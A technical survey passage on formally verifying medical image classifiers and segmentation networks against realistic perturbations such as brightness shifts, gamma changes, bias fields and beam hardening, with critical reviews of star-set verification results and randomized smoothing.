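The noise sets in the previous section let each pixel change independently by a small amount, but exposure and scanner changes affect many pixels together. A longer exposure shifts the brightness of the whole X-ray, and an MRI coil can make one side of the head brighter than the other. These changes are smooth and often larger than two grey levels. An L-infinity radius large enough to include them would also include coarse speckle that no scanner produces, and one misclassified speckled image would make the robustness claim false. A few parameters shared by all pixels describe these changes better.

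### Three changes as formulas

A *brightness shift* adds the same amount β to every pixel:

x'ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + β), with −b ≤ β ≤ b.

Here clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. If β is 10/255, a pixel at grey level 120 becomes 130 and one at 250 becomes 255. Adding β is a reasonable model of exposure when the image file stores the logarithm of the detector signal, because doubling the number of photons then adds the same constant everywhere. The model ignores the extra noise that comes with fewer photons. If the hospital's software rescales every image to the same average brightness, it removes most of the shift before the image reaches the network, so the exported network should include the rescaling.

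A *gamma change* raises every pixel to the same power:

x'ᵢ = xᵢ^γ, with γ between two limits around 1.

A power γ above 1 darkens the mid-greys, and one below 1 lightens them. For γ between 0.8 and 1.25, the new value of a pixel at level 120 can range from about 99 to 140. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial from the Vanderbilt University group that develops the verifier NNV, attributes such changes to display settings and scanner calibration.

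A *bias field* is a gradual brightness variation across an MRI scan. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) traces it to uneven magnetic fields or coil sensitivity and shows a scan in which the left side of the brain looks darker. *VHU-Net* (2025) gives the usual model,

r = b ∘ f + n,

where r is the recorded image, f the image without the variation, b the bias field and n noise. The symbol ∘ means that each pixel of f is multiplied by the value of b at the same place.

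A verifier needs b to depend on a limited number of values. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, use a polynomial,

b(u, v) = Σₜ Σ_g aₜ,g · uᵗ · v^g, with t and g from 0 to 3,

where u and v are the pixel's row and column divided by the image's height and width. This field has 16 coefficients however large the image is. The constant coefficient may vary between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 between −ε/15 and ε/15. If only the constant coefficient varies, the field multiplies every pixel by the same number, which is a simple contrast change.

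With ε = 0.06, a pixel at level 120 can take any value from about 106 to 134. But two neighbouring pixels at 120 in a 32 × 32 image stay within 0.4 levels of each other, because the field is smooth. *VHU-Net* notes that classical formulas of this kind may not approximate complex variations well, so a proof for the polynomial does not cover every real coil.

### A box around all the changed images

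The simplest way to describe such a change to a verifier is to give it the lowest and highest values each pixel can reach. For the gamma change above, the limits for pixel i are xᵢ^1.25 and xᵢ^0.8. This encoding is sound because the box formed by these limits contains every gamma-changed image. If the verifier proves that the network's answer is constant throughout the box, the answer is also constant under the gamma change.

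The box lets each pixel vary independently, even though all pixels share one γ. Two neighbouring pixels that both start at 120 stay equal under any real gamma change, but the box allows one to be 99 and the other 140. A counterexample from the box may be an image of this kind, in which case it doesn't show whether the network fails under a gamma change. For a brightness shift, the box is the L-infinity set of radius b, so this encoding is no more precise than one for independent noise.

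Slicing the range of γ reduces the problem. If a tester cuts the range from 0.8 to 1.25 into 45 slices of 0.01 and draws a box for each, no pixel's range is wider than about 1.2 grey levels. However, all 45 proofs must succeed to cover the whole range. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) cut rotations of handwritten digits by up to 40 degrees either way into 200 slices. It proved 82.1% of the slices, but it proved every slice for only 15% of the images.

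### An extra first layer

The second encoding puts a new layer in front of the network. Its only input is β, and its output is the shifted image. The weight for every pixel is 1 and the constants are the pixels of the original X-ray, so output i is β + xᵢ. After the line with the version number, the property file for a shift of up to 20 grey levels is short:

```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input B float32 [1])
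  (declare-output Y float32 [3]))

(assert (>= B[0] -0.0784314))
(assert (<= B[0] 0.0784314))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

Henriksen and Lomuscio implement the clipping with ordinary ReLUs, as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which gives 0 for negative x, 1 for x above 1, and x in between.

Because the X-ray is now part of the network, each image needs its own ONNX file. One problem set in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) used this approach to encode bias fields with ε = 0.06 on small photographs, and each image had a separate network with only 16 inputs. Such a layer cannot represent a gamma change exactly, because it computes a weighted sum and xᵢ^γ is not linear in γ.

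NNV can express the same idea without an extra layer. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define its star sets as all images of the form

x' = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear limits on the α's.

If c is the original X-ray and v₁ is an image of all ones, a single α between −b and b describes the unclipped brightness shift. Representing independent noise in each pixel requires one v per pixel.

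### A linear example

Suppose a network without hidden layers classifies X-rays of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and its margin on one image is 0.4. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the margin by wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. The absolute values of the weights sum to 39.2, an average of 0.05 per pixel. The signed weights sum to only 2 because the positive and negative weights mostly cancel.

Under independent noise of radius ε, the worst image darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. The margin falls to

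0.4 − 39.2ε,

which reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.0102, or 2.6 grey levels. Under a uniform shift the margin is

0.4 + 2β,

which reaches zero only at β = −0.2, when the whole image is 51 levels darker. (Pixels that start below level 51 turn black before that, so the exact figure depends on the image.)

The two changes can also occur together, as in the bias field model with its noise term n. A shift of up to 20 levels can reduce the margin to 0.4 − 0.157 = 0.243 before any noise, so the margin stays positive with independent noise of up to about 1.6 levels.

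The extra layer helps only if the verifier keeps track of β. Interval bounds do not, so in this example they again fail at 2.6 levels. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that, for any network, interval bounds for a brightness layer are identical to those for independent noise of the same size. Linear relaxation works backwards to β, which gives its total coefficient of 2 and the exact answer.

Splitting the input range also works well when there is only one input. In the example, if the range of shifts from −20 to +20 levels is split into 13 equal pieces, robustness can be proved even with interval bounds.

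Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, measured the difference between the two encodings for blur. They mix the original image with a blurred copy,

x' = (1 − z)·x + z·(x blurred),

so the first layer's only input is the strength z. For comparison, they also ran an older box encoding that lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and brightest pixel in its neighbourhood.

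On a ResNet-18 that classifies small photographs, the verifier using the box proved none of 50 images robust, even for the smallest blur (3 × 3 pixels), and found a counterexample in every box. With the extra layer, the same verifier proved 46 of the 50 robust for blur strengths up to 0.2 and 32 for strengths up to 1. It left no image undecided, although the network has 11.7 million parameters. Most of the counterexamples from the box were therefore not images that 3 × 3 blur could produce. However, the box also covers many other filters of the same size, so a proof for the box would have guaranteed robustness to more changes.

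### Noise and brightness shifts on two medical datasets

DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam make the most direct medical comparison in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, an undated study from Vanderbilt University. They used children's chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and images of skin lesions (DermaMNIST), both at 28 × 28 pixels. For each dataset, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a small convolutional network. The fully connected network has only 784 inputs, so they apparently converted the colour skin images to greyscale.

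Accuracy was about 83% on the X-rays but only 69% and 71% on the skin images, where always choosing the most common diagnosis would score about 67%. The study does not report results for each diagnosis, so some of the stability on skin images may come from networks that tend to predict the most common one.

For each network, they chose two sizes of noise and two of brightness shift, and used 20 correctly classified images per test. They ran both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on each of the resulting 320 instances. The table shows how many of the 40 runs per test ended as robust / counterexample / undecided. Sizes are in grey levels.

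| Network | Noise 1 | Noise 3 | Noise 5 | Shift 5 | Shift 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, fully connected | 40/0/0 | 34/6/0 | – | 34/6/0 | 30/10/0 |
| X-ray, convolutional | 40/0/0 | 38/1/1 | – | 31/4/5 | 6/19/15 |
| Skin, fully connected | – | 38/2/0 | 34/6/0 | 33/7/0 | 26/13/1 |
| Skin, convolutional | – | 20/10/10 | 4/14/22 | 8/21/11 | 0/26/14 |

In the study's comparison, Marabou and α,β-CROWN both decided 249 instances and agreed on all of them, with 200 proofs and 49 counterexamples. Agreement between two such different methods makes a software error in the proofs less likely. Marabou did not decide 71 instances within its 120-second limit, and α,β-CROWN decided 68 of these. Of those, 62 were counterexamples, so a quick PGD attack might have found many of them too.

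DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent noise and are harder to verify. Over the whole table, shifts produced 106 counterexamples and noise produced 39. But the shifts were 5 or 10 levels and the noise was 1, 3 or 5, so most of the pairings compare a larger shift with smaller noise.

Noise of radius b is at least as severe a test as a brightness shift of up to b. The noise set contains every such shift, so any image with a counterexample among the shifts also has one in the noise set.

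The only equal sizes in the table are the 5-level tests on skin images. Adding the two networks together gives:

| Size 5, skin images | Robust | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38 | 20 | 22 |
| Brightness shift | 41 | 28 | 11 |

The verifiers proved robustness in slightly more runs under the shift than under noise. They also found more counterexamples under the shift, but left twice as many noise runs undecided, and some of those images probably have counterexamples that neither tool found. The shift was easier to decide at this size, which contradicts the second conclusion.

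The counts contain errors. On the fully connected skin network, the two tools decided every run at shift 5, so if they agreed on every image, both totals would be even, but they are 33 proofs and 7 counterexamples. The same network has seven counterexamples under the shift and six under noise, which is impossible if the images were the same, and the study does not report whether they were. The table also adds up to 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 undecided runs, whereas the study's comparison of the two tools implies 406, 160 and 74. These discrepancies are as large as the differences between noise and shift at size 5.

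The study does support the narrower conclusion that a proof of robustness to small noise does not guarantee robustness to a plausible change in exposure. On the convolutional X-ray network, 38 of 40 runs were robust to noise of 3 levels, but only 6 were robust to a shift of 10 levels.

The undecided shift runs were probably avoidable. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the number of brightness or contrast settings that matter does not grow with image size, so software can try them all. If the image file stores whole grey levels, a shift of up to 10 levels up or down gives only 21 versions of an X-ray, and running the network on each of them shows whether it is robust to the shift, without a verifier. Rotation is much harder to check this way because the number of cases grows with the square of the number of pixels.

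### The three-stage check in the NNV tutorial

VeriVITAL's tutorial builds on a session that SPIE's *Neural Network Verification for Medical Imaging Analysis* (2025) announced for 18 February 2025 in San Diego. To save computing time, it checks each image in three stages:

1. Run the network on the original image, and stop if the answer is wrong.
2. Run it on two more images, one with every pixel at its lower limit and one with every pixel at its upper limit. If either answer is wrong, report "not robust" and stop.
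3. Otherwise, compute bounds for the whole set with star sets, and report "verified robust", "not robust" or "unknown".

The second stage can disprove the claim, since both images belong to the set, but it can never prove it. In the tutorial's main example, the set is noise of radius 0.02, about 5 grey levels, so the two images are the original made uniformly darker and brighter. In the linear example, the two images would have margins of 0.36 and 0.44 and both would pass, while the worst noise in the same set would lower the margin to 0.4 − 0.784 = −0.384.

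Passing the second stage does not even prove robustness to brightness shifts, because a network with hidden layers can change its prediction at a small shift and return to the original prediction at a larger one. Adding a PGD attack at this point would catch more failures with little extra computation.

The tutorial uses boxes for gamma changes and bias fields. The two limit images for gamma are real gamma-changed images, so a failure on either is a real failure. For a bias field, whether a failure on a limit image is real depends on how the user chose the limits. If the limits come from several fields, the darkest image may combine parts of all of them without matching any single field.

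When the third stage ends in "unknown", the tutorial suggests a smaller radius or NNV's exact method. Unlike the exact method, a smaller radius changes the original question to an easier one, so a report must state the radius used in the final proof.

### Proofs for bias fields in MRI

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) encoded bias fields as network operations and analysed classifiers trained on fastMRI and two sets of photographs. These classifiers had up to 11 million parameters and up to 6.5 million ReLUs. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam overlook this earlier work when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified medical networks under clinically motivated changes at a larger scale than theirs.

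Henriksen and Lomuscio then trained networks so that such proofs succeed. One of their networks, which has 17 million parameters, sorts 128 × 128 pixel slices of brain MRI scans into four tumour classes. During training, they computed bounds on the worst bias field for each image and adjusted the network to improve those bounds. One version used interval bounds for the inner layers, and the other used symbolic bounds, which track the shared coefficients. The table shows the percentage of test images proved robust.

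| ε | Ordinary training | Interval bounds | Symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 92.1 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 71.2 | 94.0 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 96.6 |

At ε = 40, the network trained with symbolic bounds was 97.4% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 97.8% for the ordinary network and 87.4% for the one trained with interval bounds. In this test, training with symbolic bounds therefore made the network robust to bias fields with very little loss of accuracy, but each pass through the training data took about 28 times as long as in ordinary training.

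The paper does not state the unit of ε, but it is presumably per cent or grey levels, since reading ε = 40 as a plain number would give a multiplier between −39 and 41, which makes no sense. In per cent, ε = 40 would let the constant coefficient vary from 0.6 to 1.4, while in grey levels it would vary only from about 0.84 to 1.16. Loose bounds may explain part of the zero for ordinary training, because the check computed bounds without splitting. The zero therefore does not show that the ordinary network is fragile, and the paper reports no attack that would settle whether it is.

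Other medical work on bias fields searches for harmful ones without proving that the network is robust to the rest. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied bias fields in chest X-rays, where poor acquisition can also cause them. *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) used the gradient to find the smooth field that most disturbs a segmentation network, then trained the network on images altered by that field. CT has its own smooth intensity error, beam hardening, which matters mainly for segmenting three-dimensional scans.

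### Rotation, blur and contrast in medical images

The MRI proofs for bias fields already cover one kind of contrast change. The constant coefficient can vary on its own, so the proofs include every uniform scaling of the image by a factor from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

There appears to be no published proof of a medical classifier's robustness to rotation or blur. Medical studies instead test these changes at fixed strengths. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) applied gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur changes at six strengths to X-ray and skin lesion classifiers. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested blur, noise, brightness, contrast and rotation changes on models that match chest X-rays to written reports. Every model got worse as the rotation increased. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam list contrast, blur and geometric changes as future work.

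The methods exist outside medicine. Brückner and Lomuscio's blur layer does not depend on the subject of the image, so a tester could apply it to X-rays unchanged. Rotation is harder because each pixel takes its value from different neighbours as the angle changes. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with contrast changes of 10% and brightness changes of 1%, but only on images of digits. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) found the worst rotation or other geometric change for a ResNet-50 on full-size photographs in a few seconds per image.

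Even a proof that a network is robust to rotated X-rays would cover only part of the effects of poor patient positioning. Tilting the detector rotates the image, but turning the patient to one side changes which ribs and vessels overlap, which rotating the pixels cannot reproduce.

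## Verifying segmentation of three-dimensional scans

A classifier assigns one label to each image, but a segmentation network assigns one to each voxel. A scan of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels therefore gets 32,768 labels, and a perturbation might change any of them. Even a two-dimensional image can produce more values than this, because the network computes a score for every class at every pixel. NNV's *Semantic Segmentation* gives the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, which has 180,224 scores.

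A tester can compute the range of every voxel's score by propagating the whole perturbation set through the network once. This takes less computation than running a verifier once for each voxel, because every run would repeat the same work in the early layers.

A limit on how many voxels change is a more useful result than a requirement that none do, which would usually be too strict. Some voxels at the edge of an organ have scores very close to the threshold, and a tiny perturbation can flip them.

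### Star sets and the layers of a U-Net

As in the previous section, a star set contains all images of the form a + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ, where the α's satisfy linear constraints. The image a is called the anchor, and the images g₁ to gₘ are called the generators.

*Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) applied star sets to a U-Net, the most common type of network for medical segmentation. TensorStars are star sets whose anchor and generators are three-dimensional arrays.

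*Convolution* replaces each voxel with a weighted sum of its neighbours plus a constant. The verifier applies the full convolution to the anchor, applies it without the constant to each generator, and leaves the constraints unchanged. The result is exact. For example, if one voxel is 3 + α and its neighbour is 4, a convolution that subtracts the neighbour from the voxel gives a new voxel of −1 + α.

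*ReLU* takes more steps. The small example in the TensorStars paper starts from this voxel, −1 + α, with α between −2 and 2:

1. Linear programming gives the voxel's range, which is −3 to 1. ReLU could therefore either keep the value or replace it with 0.
2. The verifier introduces a new variable β for the voxel's value after ReLU.
3. It adds three constraints: β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ (α + 2)/4.
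4. It sets this voxel to 0 in the anchor and in α's generator, and adds a new generator that is 1 at this voxel and 0 elsewhere.

The constraints form a triangle around the true function. At α = 1, for instance, the true value is 0, but the constraints allow β to be as high as 0.75. The verifier needed a new variable only because the range included both negative and positive values.

*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for two-dimensional images and is the source of this example. It also describes an exact version, which splits the set into one part with α ≥ 1 and another with α ≤ 1. The approximate version avoids such splits, but it can't prove that a network fails, because the extra values in the triangle may be the only ones that cause an error.

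DeepPoly, the linear relaxation method described earlier, keeps only one of the two lower limits on β, while a star set keeps both. On a medium-sized network for handwritten digits, Tran and colleagues proved 88 of 100 images robust with star sets and 38 with their own version of DeepPoly, under the largest change they tested. This added precision requires solving many linear programs.

The first half of a U-Net shrinks the scan step by step to recognise larger structures, and the second half enlarges the result back to full size. Enlarging is also a weighted sum, so star sets handle it exactly. Shrinking loses detail, so *skip connections*, the distinctive part of a U-Net, copy arrays from the first half and attach them to arrays of the same size in the second half.

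The two arrays depend on the same α's, and the verifier can keep or drop this shared dependence. Suppose the skip connection carries −1 + α, the other array contains β from the example, and the next layer computes β − (−1 + α). If both arrays share α, the constraints give the exact range, 0 to 3. If the verifier renames α in the copy, so the arrays vary independently, the range becomes −1 to 4, and the following ReLU needs a new variable that it would not need with the exact range. Stuart and Duggirala nonetheless chose renaming because it made the array calculations faster.

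After the last layer, the verifier compares the range of each voxel's score with the threshold for "kidney". If the whole range lies on one side, the voxel is guaranteed to get the same label for every image in the set. Otherwise the verifier cannot decide the label, and the voxel is called unstable.

### A kidney network under three changes

Stuart and Duggirala trained a three-dimensional U-Net on 30 CT scans from KiTS to separate kidney from background. They shrank the scans from 128 to 32 voxels per side and removed the pooling layers, which left about 460,000 ReLU operations. They report a final training loss below 0.001 but no Dice score, so it is unclear how well the network segments a new patient's kidneys.

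They tested three scans, numbered 35, 36 and 37, under three kinds of change:

- *Darkening* gives each voxel above a chosen intensity T a new value between 0 and ε times its old one.
- *Beam hardening* lowers the intensity in the middle of a slice by an amount δ. The reduction fades to zero at the edges.
- *Patches* replace the intensities at one location with values between 100 and 102.

Beam hardening is a fault that occurs in real CT scans. An X-ray beam contains mixed energies, and the body absorbs the low-energy part first. The remaining beam penetrates more easily, so the reconstruction software underestimates the density in the middle of the body, and the image looks too dark there. (A CT scanner measures the X-rays that pass through the body, although Stuart and Duggirala write that weak beams fail to reflect from the centre.) The change needs only one generator, because the single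 number δ controls every voxel.

To summarise the results, they define a voxel as fragile if at least one image in the perturbation set gives it a different label than the original scan does. Then

fragility = number of fragile voxels / number of voxels labelled kidney in the original scan.

The denominator matters because most of a scan is background. Scan 36 has 32,768 voxels, but only about 151 are kidney. If 42 voxels change, its fragility is 42/151 ≈ 0.28, even though 99.87% of all labels stay the same.

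Fragility also limits how much overlap can be lost. If it is 0.2, the worst case for any image in the set is that one fifth of the kidney disappears, which gives a Dice score of 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.89 between the old and new outlines.

The table gives the number of provably changed voxels, the number of undecided voxels and the run time in hours and minutes. Stuart and Duggirala used a 32-core computer with 256 GB of memory and a graphics processor.

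| Change | Scan 35 | Scan 36 | Scan 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkening, T = 240, ε = 0.005 | 1 / 0 / 0:44 | 0 / 0 / 0:44 | 1 / 0 / 0:44 |
| Darkening, T = 200, ε = 0.005 | 5 / 0 / 0:57 | 5 / 0 / 1:17 | 2 / 0 / 1:00 |
| Darkening, T = 200, ε = 0.015 | 5 / 0 / 7:58 | 5 / 0 / 14:47 | 2 / 0 / 5:52 |
| Darkening, T = 128, ε = 0.005 | 41 / 1 / 35:20 | – | – |
| Darkening, T = 128, ε = 0.01 | Out of time | – | – |
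| Beam hardening, one layer, δ = 50–51 | 18 / 1 / 18:01 | 27 / 1 / 83:31 | 25 / 0 / 15:12 |
| Beam hardening, four layers, δ = 50–150 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Patch, size 1 | 2 / 0 / 0:45 | 1 / 0 / 0:46 | 2 / 0 / 0:46 |
| Patch, size 3 | 26 / 3 / 17:38 | 39 / 3 / 159:07 | 14 / 1 / 41:40 |
| Patch, size 5 | Out of time | Out of time | Out of time |

Of the 38 runs in the full results, 31 finished, four exceeded the time limit of about a week, and three ran out of memory. The method was precise whenever it finished, leaving at most three voxels undecided. Reported fragility ranged from 0 to 0.33. Beam hardening in a single layer changed labels in several layers, which is plausible because each convolution mixes neighbouring slices.

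Run times for the same network ranged from 44 minutes to more than 159 hours. Tran and colleagues had already observed that the size of the perturbation set matters most, and that methods like theirs handle large networks only when the set is small.

Even the easiest runs were slow. Verifying scan 35 with T = 240 took 44 minutes, although the darkening changed only one voxel. The run ended with 18 generators, so almost none of the 460,000 ReLUs needed a new variable. Most of the time probably went on linear programs, since the method as described solves two for every ReLU. Tran and colleagues first estimate the range of each ReLU's input by simple arithmetic and solve linear programs only where the estimate includes both positive and negative values, which might save much of this time. Stuart and Duggirala instead spread the linear programs over many processor cores and moved the convolutions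 to the graphics processor, which cut the total time of eleven test runs by a factor of 10.8.

### What "provably misclassified" means here

Stuart and Duggirala call a voxel provably misclassified if its label differs from its original label on every image in the perturbation set. A set that contains the original scan can't have any such voxels, because every voxel has its original label on that scan. The table lists up to 41 provably misclassified voxels, so the sets with these voxels must exclude the original scan.

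The beam hardening runs that finished start at a reduction of 50 intensity units, about a fifth of the full scale of 255, so none includes a reduction of zero. The values in a patch range from 100 to 102, regardless of the original values.

Darkening is the most misleading of the three. In the paper's example, a voxel of intensity 200 with ε = 0.005 may take any value between 0 and 1. This almost erases the voxel, whereas a loss of up to 0.5% would leave it between 199 and 200. Tran and colleagues used the same rule on handwritten digits, where it deletes parts of a white pen stroke. In a CT scan, it blackens some of the brightest voxels, such as those in bone, and no ordinary exposure fault does that.

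The results for different values of ε also suggest that the erasure causes the damage. With T = 200, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.015 left the number of changed voxels the same in all three scans, although the run on scan 36 took more than eleven times as long.

Running the network once on any altered scan in the set would therefore have revealed all the changed voxels without a verifier, because a voxel that changes on every image in the set also changes on that one. The proof adds a guarantee about the other voxels. In the size-3 patch test on scan 36, all but 42 of the 32,768 labels are certain to stay the same for every intensity the set allows. This guarantee covers only a narrow range of images around one heavily altered scan.

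A set that includes the original would be more informative. For beam hardening, δ could run from 0 to 51. A tester could cut this range into slices of width 1 and verify each separately, as with the gamma changes in the previous section. If every slice took as long as the finished run on scan 35, all 51 would take about 38 days. Running the network at a thousand values of δ would take a tiny fraction of that time and probably find nearly all the fragile voxels, though it would prove nothing about the values in between.

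The fragility scores have other weaknesses. Each scan has only 74 to 173 kidney voxels, so one voxel changes the score by about 0.01. Most of these voxels are also at the organ's edge. Even in a solid block of 4 × 4 × 5 voxels, only 12 of the 80 do not touch the background. At 128 voxels per side, the same kidney would have 64 times as many voxels, with a smaller share at the edge, so its fragility could be quite different. A voxel also counts as misclassified if its label differs from the network's own earlier output, so if the network had outlined the kidney wrongly, some of the changes could be corrections.

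Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent:

- The kidney in scan 36 has between 125 and 152 voxels depending on the test, although the column is supposed to count voxels in the unaltered scan. The reported fragilities fit a constant size of about 151.
- For the size-1 patch on scan 35, two changed voxels out of 169 give a fragility of 0.012, but the table has 0.006.
- The text describes a patch of size n as n × n × n voxels, yet the size-3 patch has three generators, while 27 independent voxels would need 27. The patch either contained only three voxels or changed them in groups.
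- According to the abstract, altering under 3% of the input can misclassify up to 20% of the output voxels. The largest number of changed voxels, 41, is about 0.13% of the output. The 20% makes sense only as a share of the kidney, and even then some results exceed it.

### Was this the first such proof?

Other researchers had worked on verifying the robustness of neural networks in medical imaging before Stuart and Duggirala, who write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first such work. The bias field proofs for MRI classifiers date from 2021. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, published guarantees based on random sampling for chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) applied formal verification to the segmentation of multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional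 MRI scans in *FMitF*, a conference poster from Vanderbilt University that gives no figures.

Outside medicine, *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (2021) used star sets on two-dimensional images containing several handwritten digits. It measured the percentage of pixels with provably robust labels and a worst-case version of IoU. To save time, users could choose what share of the linear programs to solve. The paper also found that networks with fewer ReLU layers were easier to verify, which could help developers design medical networks with verification in mind. The new contribution of the TensorStars study appears to be its detailed results for a three-dimensional U-Net with skip connections.

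Stuart and Duggirala also argue that existing tools could not have verified their network. They could not get α,β-CROWN to work on it, and the tool's developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs. The extra first layer described in the previous section would let the VNN-LIB format express beam hardening, because the layer's only input would be δ and its output would be the darkened scan. Their second argument, that the format cannot express beam hardening because one variable affects many voxels, is therefore too strong.

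### VolumeStar

VolumeStar, part of the 2026 release NNV3, is another star set for three-dimensional data. NNV's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* defines VolumeStar's anchor and generators as four-dimensional arrays (height, width, channel, and either depth or time). The same code can therefore process the slices of a scan or the frames of a video.

NNV's release summary describes VolumeStar as "first-of-its-kind" for video classification and three-dimensional medical networks, but the published evidence covers only video. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a classifier of four-frame videos of handwritten digits, using ten videos and L-infinity radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255. At each radius, it proved the classifier robust on seven of the ten videos and left three undecided, taking 36 to 38 seconds on average. For medical segmentation, they instead used NNV3's sampling-based mode on two-dimensional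 lung X-rays.

VeriVITAL's tutorial includes a short program for applying VolumeStar to a CT or MRI classifier, but no results. The documented layers for VolumeStar are three-dimensional convolution, average pooling, activation functions such as ReLU, and flattening. A U-Net would also need three-dimensional enlargement and the joining of arrays at skip connections. TensorStars support both operations, but they are not among the documented layers for VolumeStar.

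Memory is another obstacle. Independent noise in every voxel of a 32 × 32 × 32 scan needs 32,768 generators, each with 32,768 values. Stored in full at four bytes per value, they take up about 4.3 GB before the first layer multiplies the number of channels, or about 17.6 TB for a scan with 128 voxels per side. Software can store the initial generators compactly because nearly all their values are zero, but each convolution fills in more of them. Stuart and Duggirala avoided the problem by letting at most 50 voxels vary independently.

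Smaller perturbation sets help if they are realistic. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) object in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* that the usual noise sets for video assume an attacker can alter every frame. The same objection applies to an attack on a scan, but not to ordinary scanner noise, which affects every slice.

Stuart and Duggirala acknowledge that clinics do not use networks as small as theirs. They aim to verify scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels, which they estimate will require at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Such a scan has 4,096 times as many voxels as the scans they tested. Even if run time grew only in proportion to the number of voxels, their fastest proof would take about 125 days and their slowest about 74 years.

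## Obtaining guarantees by random sampling

The verifiers in the previous sections track a whole perturbation set through every layer, and on large networks they run out of time or memory. Sampling methods only need to run the network many times on randomly altered copies of an image. They work with any network that a computer can run, but their guarantees come with conditions that a proof does not have.

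### Randomized smoothing step by step

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an X-ray x, g adds random noise to every pixel, passes the noisy copy to f, and repeats this with fresh noise. Its answer is the majority answer:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent for each pixel. An image x' close to x has almost the same noisy copies as x, so if effusion wins by a large majority at x, it must also win at x'. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, state the exact result, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If f answers "effusion" with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g answers "effusion" for every image within an L2 distance of

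R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Its value is 0 for p = 0.5, about 0.67 for p = 0.75 and about 1.28 for p = 0.9. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst-case f compatible with p, which outputs "effusion" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. For the noisy input to land on the effusion side with probability p, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving x that distance straight towards the boundary reduces the probability of "effusion" to exactly one half. For any other f with the same p, x can move at least as far before "effusion" loses its majority.

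Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Run f on n new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for p that holds with confidence 1 − α, such as 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above 0.5, report the class and R. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

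Step 2 needs new copies because a class that won the first draw by luck would otherwise benefit from the same luck twice.

Even if f gives the same answer on all n copies, the lower limit is only α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, this gives:

| Copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit for p | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

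Using a thousand times as many noisy copies of the input makes the certified radius only two and a half times as large. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises the amount of computation this requires and the small chance of a false certificate, which it considers unacceptable in security-critical uses. The computation is the more serious problem in medicine, since a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is small compared with the ordinary error rate of most diagnostic networks.

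### Why the guarantee does not cover the original network

The theorem guarantees the robustness of the smoothed classifier g, not of the original network f. Suppose f outputs "effusion" everywhere around an X-ray except in one tiny region, where it outputs "no finding". Random noise almost never lands in that region, so p, the probability that f outputs "effusion" under noise, is close to 1 and the certified radius is large. But every image in the region is still a counterexample for f, and an attack may find one. A hospital that certifies g and then installs f therefore has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, it has to run g for every patient, which takes a hundred or more runs of f per image.

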